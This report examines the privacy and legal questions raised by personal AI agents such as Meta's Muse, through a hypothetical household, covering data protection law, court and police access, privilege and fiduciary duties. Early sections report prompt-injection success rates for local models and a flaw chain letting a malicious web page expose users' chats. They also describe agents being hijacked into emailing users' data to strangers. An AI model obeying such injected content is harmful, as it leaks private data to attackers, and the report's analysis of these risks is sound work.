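| Model | Prompt injections that succeeded | Privacy violations when using memory | Needed details it included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 28.4% | 26.4% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 25.6% | 12.1% | 53.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 (27B) | 40.3% | 53.4% | 66.9% |

If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of three hostile emails would succeed against Muse Glimmer would be about 63%. The best cloud models resist far more attacks in their makers' tests, but those tests use different attacks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A home user also lacks the extra classifiers that a cloud operator runs. Ruth's agent could keep her mail private from Meta but still send it to a stranger. She would also have to install updates and keep the agent's control page off the internet.

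Some home setups don't keep the text at home either. In Hugging Face's instructions for connecting Muse Glimmer to OpenClaw, the model runs on a rented server in Hugging Face's cloud. To keep her text at home, Ruth would have to follow the instructions on the same page for running the model locally.

A sensible compromise is to use a local model for reading and a cloud agent for acting. The local model could read Sam's referral letter and write "book a follow-up within two weeks". The cloud agent would receive only that line and whatever the clinic asks for.

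### Services built for privacy

Confer, Marlinspike's chatbot, protects users' data from the operator without requiring a computer at home. According to *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* (Goodin, 2026), its design makes the data unreadable to the operator, hackers and the police. All its software is open source, including the language models, and users can check cryptographically that the service is running it. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, describes a similar service in its *Security Model*. Encrypted requests go straight into the protected environment, and neither Cohere's staff nor the cloud provider can read them.

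Incognito Chat shows that Meta can offer this to ordinary consumers too. But it is harder to provide for agents than for chatbots. Confer can answer a question about penicillin without connecting to anything else, whereas an agent has to sign in to the clinic, and the clinic sees what the agent does there.

### Who can still obtain what

The table assumes that each system works as designed. For the confidential cloud agent, it also assumes that the language model runs in protected memory, which Meta hasn't confirmed for Muse. A court can demand only data that someone still holds, though it may be able to order a company to keep more.

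| Who wants the data | Ordinary cloud agent | Confidential cloud agent | Agent at home, model in the cloud | Agent and model at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator or model company | Potentially everything the agent reads, writes and remembers | Account details, and the timing and amount of traffic | The text that the model reads at each step | Nothing |
| Connected service, such as the email company | Its own records and the agent's requests | The same | The same | The same |
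| Outside attacker | Whatever a hijacked agent sends out, or many users' data after a break-in at the operator | Whatever a hijacked agent sends out | Whatever a hijacked agent sends out, or everything on the home computer after a break-in | The same as with a cloud model, except for any copies at the model company |
| Court | The operator's and the services' records | Account details, the services' records, and possibly data on the user's devices | The home computer, the services' records and any text the model company keeps | The home computer and the services' records |

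None of these arrangements removes the data that the connected services already hold. If Ruth's mailbox is with Google, Google has her sister's emails whichever agent she chooses. The confidential and home versions prevent another company from combining those emails with her bank records and Sam's appointments.

### Hijacked agents and abuse monitoring

Hiding a user's data from the operator doesn't stop a hijacked agent from emailing that data to a thief. The attestation remains valid during such an attack because the approved software is still running.

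*Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 24 November 2026) reported that researchers had found a chain of flaws that could let a single malicious web page expose a user's Muse chats. The attacker wouldn't have needed Meta's access to the virtual machine, so removing that access wouldn't by itself stop this kind of attack.

Limiting what the operator can see could also make some attacks harder to notice. If a thousand agents suddenly sent mail to the same unfamiliar address, an operator that could see their traffic might spot the pattern and block the address, while one that saw only encrypted data might miss it. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* also observes that such a system makes it harder to target ads and to have people review flagged conversations. Most users would welcome less ad targeting, but human reviewers look for people who use AI to plan fraud or violence.

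Operators can keep some of this monitoring. Meta could run Muse's safety classifiers inside the protected memory, where they could block a suspicious message without showing it to anyone at the company. A victim could also choose to send Meta the relevant part of a log, much as WhatsApp users can report an encrypted message, but such reporting doesn't help when the user is committing the fraud.

Meta could also collect counts, such as how many agents had contacted a new address that day, without learning which users the agents belonged to. But if only one agent in a small town contacts a cancer clinic, the count may be enough to identify the agent's owner.

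## Legal duties, enforcement and access by courts

Both the law and Meta's own rules limit what the company may do with Ruth's files. Britain and the EU have general data protection laws that cover almost every company handling personal data. The United States has no federal law of this kind, so officials there rely mostly on consumer protection law and state privacy laws. Courts and police can demand an operator's records even if the operator has followed every rule.

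### Who is responsible for an agent

In a January 2026 report, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, examined how the law applies to agents. The law puts most duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The report's legal chapter, *Data protection and privacy risks*, says a company can't blame its agent for a mistake. An agent is not a legal entity, and a company that can't fully predict what its agent will do still decides whether to release it and how much risk to accept.

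If Ruth lived in Manchester, data protection law would exempt her own use of the agent as a purely personal or household activity, so her sister couldn't accuse her of breaking it by letting software read a letter. The exemption doesn't cover Meta, the operator. Meta could argue that it only carries out Ruth's instructions, which would make it a "processor" with fewer duties. That is plausible when Muse sends an email she asked for, but much less so for the hourly pages on her friends and relatives, which Muse writes on Meta's instructions. The argument fails for training, which Meta does for its own purposes.

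The ICO also doubts that the public knows enough to maintain an agent's safeguards or fix its problems, so it expects suppliers to make the product suitable before they sell it. On this view, an operator can't meet its duties just by offering a long page of permission settings.

### Purposes and data minimisation

A controller must have a clear purpose for using personal data and tell people what that purpose is. Under the rule of data minimisation, the data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for that purpose. To pay the electricity bill, Ruth's agent needs the bill, her bank balance and perhaps last month's payment, but not her mail from 2012.

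But Ruth got an agent to do more than pay one bill. If the purpose is "to help Ruth with whatever comes up", almost anything in her accounts might be necessary one day. The ICO warns against purposes drawn so broadly that they cover every possible operation. It also says companies shouldn't give agents access to information only because it might be useful in future.

Some of the companies and experts the ICO consulted replied that an agent with more context learns faster and gives better help. They have a point, since a dot that contacts its user only when something needs attention has to read all the new mail to find out what does. This justifies reading the mail, but not keeping a page on everyone who sent it. Muse's notes on the "tensions and alliances" among a user's friends are hard to reconcile with data minimisation, because Muse writes them before anyone has asked for help with a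 task that needs them, such as a seating plan.

Others consulted by the ICO suggested that an agent could start with little access and get more once it had worked properly for a while. Ruth's agent could begin with this year's bills and ask for the rest of the mailbox when a task required it. Operators could build this today, though it would mean more interruptions. Email companies would have to issue tokens that cover only part of a mailbox.

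### Sensitive data

The law gives extra protection to "special category" data, which include information about health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. A controller needs an additional legal ground to use them, such as the person's explicit consent.

The ICO applies the same requirement to facts that an agent infers. If Ruth's agent infers from a pharmacy receipt and a series of two-hour appointments that she is ill, it has created health data that nobody provided. The operator has to assess beforehand whether the agent could do this. If so, the operator must either find a legal ground and warn people, or restrict the agent's ability to draw such conclusions.

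Consent is valid only if people have a real choice, for instance because the agent also works without the sensitive data. Ruth can consent for herself and, as a parent, for Sam while he is young, but not for a friend who mentions her own chemotherapy in an email. None of the other legal grounds seems to let an operator keep a note about that friend's illness, and this may be the weakest point in the legal case for agents like Muse in Europe. A regulator would probably be more lenient about an agent that read the email, drafted a reply and kept nothing.

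### Automated decisions

People have further rights when software, without meaningful human involvement, makes a decision about them that has legal or similarly significant effects. The company must tell them about the decision, let them contest it and have a human review it if they ask.

Most of what Ruth's agent does, such as declining an invitation, is too minor for the rules to apply. They matter more for agents that businesses use. The ICO gives the example of a lettings company whose agent judges a would-be tenant from incorrect information. If this happened to Ruth's sister, she could demand that a person review the decision, but the ICO expects such errors to become harder to trace as agents draw on more sources. The incorrect information could come from Ruth's own agent, if the lettings company sent Ruth a reference form and the agent filled it in from its page on her sister.

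### Rights for people who never signed up

A company that gets personal data from someone else must normally inform the people concerned, even if it has no relationship with them. The ICO calls a failure to do so "invisible processing". Taken literally, the rule would require Meta to contact everyone mentioned in Ruth's mailbox. An exception applies where this would take disproportionate effort, and an operator would surely rely on it. The operator would then have to protect those people in other ways, such as by publishing a general notice, though few of them would read it.

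Ruth's sister could also ask Meta for a copy of any data it holds about her, and have errors corrected. To answer, Meta would have to search virtual machines that it has promised to keep private. The search might also turn up Ruth's secrets, which Meta couldn't simply send to her sister.

If Ruth used the planned Confidential VM, the strongest technical protection, Meta shouldn't be able to search it, so her sister's right of access would have little effect. The sister is probably still better off, because a page that no company can read is less dangerous to her than one that a company can read, even if she can request a copy. But if the page wrongly says that she drinks, she would depend on Ruth to notice the error.

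### British and European regulators

British regulators have so far relied mainly on negotiation. In October 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reported that ten AI developers had changed their data practices after talks with the ICO. The ICO's Richard Nevinson warned that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) set out how existing rules on profiling, inferred data and user choice apply to AI in advertising, including agents that shop for consumers.

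Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November. Before the launch, the ICO told Meta that both users and the wider public, which includes people like Ruth's sister, must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data, according to a statement by the regulator's chief executive, Paul Arnold (*Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse*, 2026). Meta agreed to a voluntary scheme under which the ICO will monitor Muse and receive reports on it.

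The competition and consumer regulator, the CMA (2026), said the same day that consumer law applies to Muse as to any other product. Meta must describe the agent clearly, leave out nothing important and offer fair terms. Meta had revised Muse's terms in talks with the CMA, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026), but the CMA didn't disclose which clauses had changed.

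Talks before a launch can fix a bad design before it harms anyone, which a fine can't do. The regulators have some leverage, because the ICO can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover and the CMA up to 10%. But the revised clauses and the reports to the ICO aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta gave up anything important. The regulators seem to think more is needed, as the CMA, the ICO and two others wrote jointly to ministers about personal agents on 16 November.

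Muse reached the EU on 7 December, according to Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026). The European Commission had confirmed in late November that Meta had announced the launch, but *Meta Muse* (Schock, 2026) points out that the Commission didn't approve it. Such products don't need advance approval. Meta's main data protection regulator in the EU is Ireland's, because Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin.

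The EU can fine a company up to 4% of its yearly revenue, or $8 billion on revenue of about $200 billion, but cases are slow. The Irish regulator fined Meta a record €1.2 billion in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, after an inquiry that began in August 2020. A case of that length about Muse would end in late 2029, when its agents could have three years of notes.

### Montana's investigation

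Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced on 23 November 2026 that he was leading a group of states in an investigation of Muse. His office sent Meta a civil investigative demand, a formal order for documents that attorneys general use before they decide whether to sue. As Vikram reports from Knudsen's press release, it covers:

- every document on how Meta uses the data of Muse users
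- any profile or page that Muse creates "for every person in the user's life"
- minors' use of Muse, and how well its age checks work

The investigators want to know whether weaknesses in Muse's safety and security violated the state's consumer protection laws. Meta has 30 days to respond, so its answer is due in late December. Knudsen's office didn't name the other states.

Knudsen spoke of "troubling allegations", and the evidence for them varies. The allegation about profiles is the best supported, since Meta didn't dispute TIME's account of Muse's instructions. 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* also lists the claim that Muse may read emails and texts without permission. Meta has contested the best-known complaint of this kind, Jason Aten's. Before the investigation became public, Meta told Reuters that many of the messages that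 appeared to show other people's bank balances were hallucinations.

The station combines two separate reports when it writes that balances may have leaked "across accounts through shared chat links". One was about documents exposed through shared links, and the other was about balances that appeared in a Meta employee's own Muse. Knudsen can find out whether those balances were real because, unlike reporters, he can order Meta to produce its records.

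Montana should be able to win a case about the profiles without proving that data leaked, because consumer protection law generally forbids misleading customers about a product. The state could argue that "remembers what matters to you" is a misleading description of a system that writes pages on the user's relatives. Meta could reply that users can open those pages and read them.

This is Knudsen's second large case against Meta in a year, but the earlier one wasn't about privacy. According to the Wisconsin DOJ, the nationwide settlement of August 2026 concerned the states' allegations that Meta had designed features of Instagram to addict children.

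The FTC has not publicly announced a case over Muse, but it could use its 2020 order against Meta, which requires a privacy review of each "new or modified" practice. The Center for Digital Democracy (2025) argued in a letter to the FTC that using AI conversations for advertising was plainly such a practice. An agent that reads people's mail is almost certainly one too. The FTC could therefore ask for the review that Meta did before Muse's launch and compare it with what employees were reporting internally.

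### Police access

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment usually requires police to get a warrant from a judge before they search a person's papers. The third-party doctrine is an exception for information that a person voluntarily gives to someone else. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a man had no protected privacy interest in his bank's records of his account. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials.

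An agent's operator is a third party, and Ruth gave it nearly everything, but the third-party doctrine has limits. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled that they needed one, because the records revealed so much about his life and because it is practically impossible to avoid creating them. A federal appeals court had already held in 2010 that the content of emails is protected, and large technology companies now insist on a warrant before handing over content.

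Police would therefore probably need a warrant for the sister's letters in Ruth's virtual machine. The agent's log is harder to classify. An entry for a $140 payment to the power company resembles a bank record. But over a year, the log also shows when Ruth is away, which doctors the family sees and whom she writes to, so *Carpenter* is the better comparison. However, a court could reasonably say that using an agent is more of a choice than carrying a phone.

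Even when police need a warrant, they can obtain more from a search if the person uses an agent. Police would previously have approached three organisations for Ruth's mail, her payments and Sam's appointments. Now they can get much of this from one operator, with summaries. In October 2025, Forbes reported what it described as the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, in a child abuse investigation. That investigation justified a search, but the same legal route is open in less serious cases.

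In the EU, rules that took effect in August 2026 let authorities in one member state order an operator in another to hand over evidence within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency.

### Private lawsuits and the ChatGPT logs

People who are suing each other can also demand evidence. In a divorce, for example, a husband might seek information about his wife's finances from the company that operates her AI agent. The US Stored Communications Act forbids email and storage companies to give the content of customers' messages to a private litigant, but it isn't clear whether this ban covers agent operators. Companies that store or process customers' data are covered only if they aren't authorised to access the content for other purposes, so an operator that trains on it by default may not qualify.

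The husband's lawyer could more simply send the subpoena to Ruth. She can export Muse's files, so they are under her control. A page on her sister's new address and money worries would save the lawyer from reading 14 years of mail, though parts of the page could be wrong. Once Ruth has the subpoena, she can't safely tell Muse to forget the divorce, because a court can punish people for destroying evidence. Even if she does nothing, Muse's hourly updates might overwrite a relevant note.

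A court can order a company to keep the data of users who have no part in a lawsuit. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's records to see how often it reproduced their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. Some business customers were exempt. Users who objected tried to join the case, but Wang turned them down. The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025.

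Wang then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He reasoned that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, and that sampling, de-identification and limits on who could see the conversations protected users well enough.

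Those safeguards are reasonable for questions about recipes and homework, but they would work less well for agents, whose logs contain letters from people who never voluntarily gave OpenAI anything. A referral letter with the names removed still describes a particular child's illness. Courts should therefore first ask whether counts or a much smaller sample would answer the question. The case also shows that a judge can override an operator's deletion period.

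### Privilege and conversations with AI

Attorney–client privilege normally prevents courts from demanding what a client tells a lawyer in confidence to get legal advice. A related rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Two US rulings in February 2026 considered how these protections apply to the use of chatbots.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a business executive accused of fraud had used Claude to work on his defence and then sent the results to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that prosecutors could use the documents. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on chats and disclose them to the authorities, so the executive couldn't expect confidentiality. His lawyers also hadn't asked him to do the work, and Rakoff indicated that the result might have been different if they had.

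In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman in Michigan represented herself against her former employer, which asked for her ChatGPT material. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the request. He treated ChatGPT as a tool, so using it to prepare her case was no more a disclosure to an opponent than using a word processor. The two decisions are easier to reconcile because she was acting as her own lawyer and the executive wasn't.

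Neither case involved an agent with access to a mailbox. If Ruth's lawyer emails her about a dispute with a neighbour, the email stays privileged even though Google stores it, and a summary in her agent's memory should be privileged too. But the neighbour's lawyer could cite Rakoff's reliance on the privacy policy to argue against privilege. Ruth would be wise to switch off training on her data and to discuss the dispute with her lawyer rather than with her agent.

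In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to keep its logs, Sam Altman called for something like an "AI privilege", saying that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. Many people tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell a therapist, and fear of a subpoena may stop some from looking for help.

OpenAI would also benefit from such a privilege, because it would have to produce fewer logs in lawsuits against it. Lawyers and doctors have privileges along with strict duties to the client, including confidentiality, but AI companies have no equivalent duties. A privilege would keep conversations from the court, while the company could still read them and train on them. It is also a poor fit for agents, because courts have always been able to see payments, bookings and letters to third parties, and they shouldn't lose that evidence just because software produced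 it. A narrower rule could protect requests for medical, legal or psychological help but still let courts order disclosure of the record of what the agent did.

### A duty of loyalty

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed fiduciary duties for technology companies in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, must act in another person's interest. Balkin argued that online companies resemble fiduciaries because people depend on them, reveal a lot to them and can't check what they do. He would give them duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though lighter ones than a doctor's.

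Lina Khan and David Pozen attacked the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), two years before Khan became head of the FTC. They made several objections:

- A company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, whose interests can conflict with those of users.
- A doctor doesn't earn most of her income by selling access to her patients, while Facebook earns nearly all of its income from advertisers. A duty of loyalty would either forbid its main business or mean very little.
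- The proposal treats large platforms as trustworthy professionals, which could distract lawmakers from reducing their power.

Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors have to obey the law whatever shareholders want, so a duty to users would only limit how the company may make money. He also saw no reason why Congress couldn't adopt both fiduciary duties and stronger competition law. His argument about shareholders is more convincing than Khan and Pozen's, but they were right that the doctor analogy fit Facebook poorly.

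A duty of loyalty suits an AI agent much better than a social network. Ruth asks her agent to choose a cottage and spend her money, whereas she doesn't ask a social network to act for her. A human who did this for her would normally owe her loyalty under the law of agency, which is why Wagman and Genasci Smith and her colleagues have revived the idea for AI agents. The objection about income is also weaker, because an operator can earn its income from subscriptions.

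The main danger now is that disclosure alone will satisfy the duty. Human agents can usually accept a commission if the client knows about it and agrees. An operator could get that agreement with a sentence on the sign-up screen, and Ruth would tap "accept" as she does with cookie banners. A useful law would therefore ban some conduct outright, such as revealing her spending limit to a seller. It should also require operators to record which options the agent compared, because otherwise nobody could show that the agent had passed over a better cottage.

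### Limits on combining data

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) directly limits what the largest platforms may do with data. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies that the European Commission has designated because they control important platforms ("core platform services"). Meta is a gatekeeper because of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, among others. OpenAI wasn't among the seven companies designated in 2023 and 2024.

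A gatekeeper may not combine personal data from a core platform service with data from its other services unless the user specifically agrees. Muse is not currently a core platform service, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026), but Instagram is, so Meta needs the user's consent to combine data from the two in either direction.

Users must have a real choice about whether to consent. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million because it made Facebook and Instagram users either accept personalised ads based on combined data or pay for a version without ads. By the same logic, Meta would have to offer Europeans a version of Muse that works properly without their Instagram history.

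Muse seems to fit the DMA's definition of a "virtual assistant", one of the types of service that can be designated as a core platform service. The definition covers software that handles a person's requests and "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". The usual threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Muse had about 11.2 million accounts in total by late November, according to 96.7 KISS FM. The Commission can designate a smaller service after an investigation, but it would have to show that Muse was already an important gateway or soon would be.

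The DMA also gives users a right to portability, which lets them have their data sent to another company continuously and free of charge. A European could use it to supply a rival agent with their Instagram data. It wouldn't cover a Gmail mailbox, because the Commission decided in 2023 not to designate Gmail. The GDPR has a general right to portability, but regulators interpret it as covering data that people provided or generated, not a company's conclusions about them, which make up most of an agent's notes. Meta lets Muse users export their agent's notes anyway, but dot users would depend on OpenAI choosing to do the same.

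All these rules let users agree to have their data combined, which is what they want from an agent. The DMA is most useful where it separates that agreement from others, so that Ruth can let Muse see her Instagram messages to plan a party without letting Instagram see her bills.

The table applies both approaches to Ruth's household, as if it were in the EU and Congress-style fiduciary proposals had become law there.

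| Situation | Duty of loyalty | Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|
| The agent prefers a cottage whose owner pays the operator more | Forbidden, or allowed only if Ruth knows and agrees | No change while Muse is not designated |
| Meta wants to use Muse's notes for Instagram ads | Probably forbidden if it works against her interests | Allowed only with her specific consent |
| Ruth moves to another agent | The operator would have to hand over her records and couldn't obstruct her | A right to transfer Instagram data, but not Muse's notes |
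| The agent adds the sister's Instagram posts to its page on her | Little help, since the duty is to Ruth | Arguably needs the sister's consent |
| A court demands Ruth's files | The operator might have to warn her and challenge an excessive demand | No change |

The duty of loyalty would make the bigger difference for Ruth, because it governs what the agent does with her money every day. But it could work against her sister, since a loyal agent might keep the note "may ask Ruth for a loan" to help Ruth prepare for the request. Data minimisation protects the sister better than either approach, because it can stop the operator from keeping the page at all. If the sister lives in a US state without a privacy law, she has no general right to demand it.
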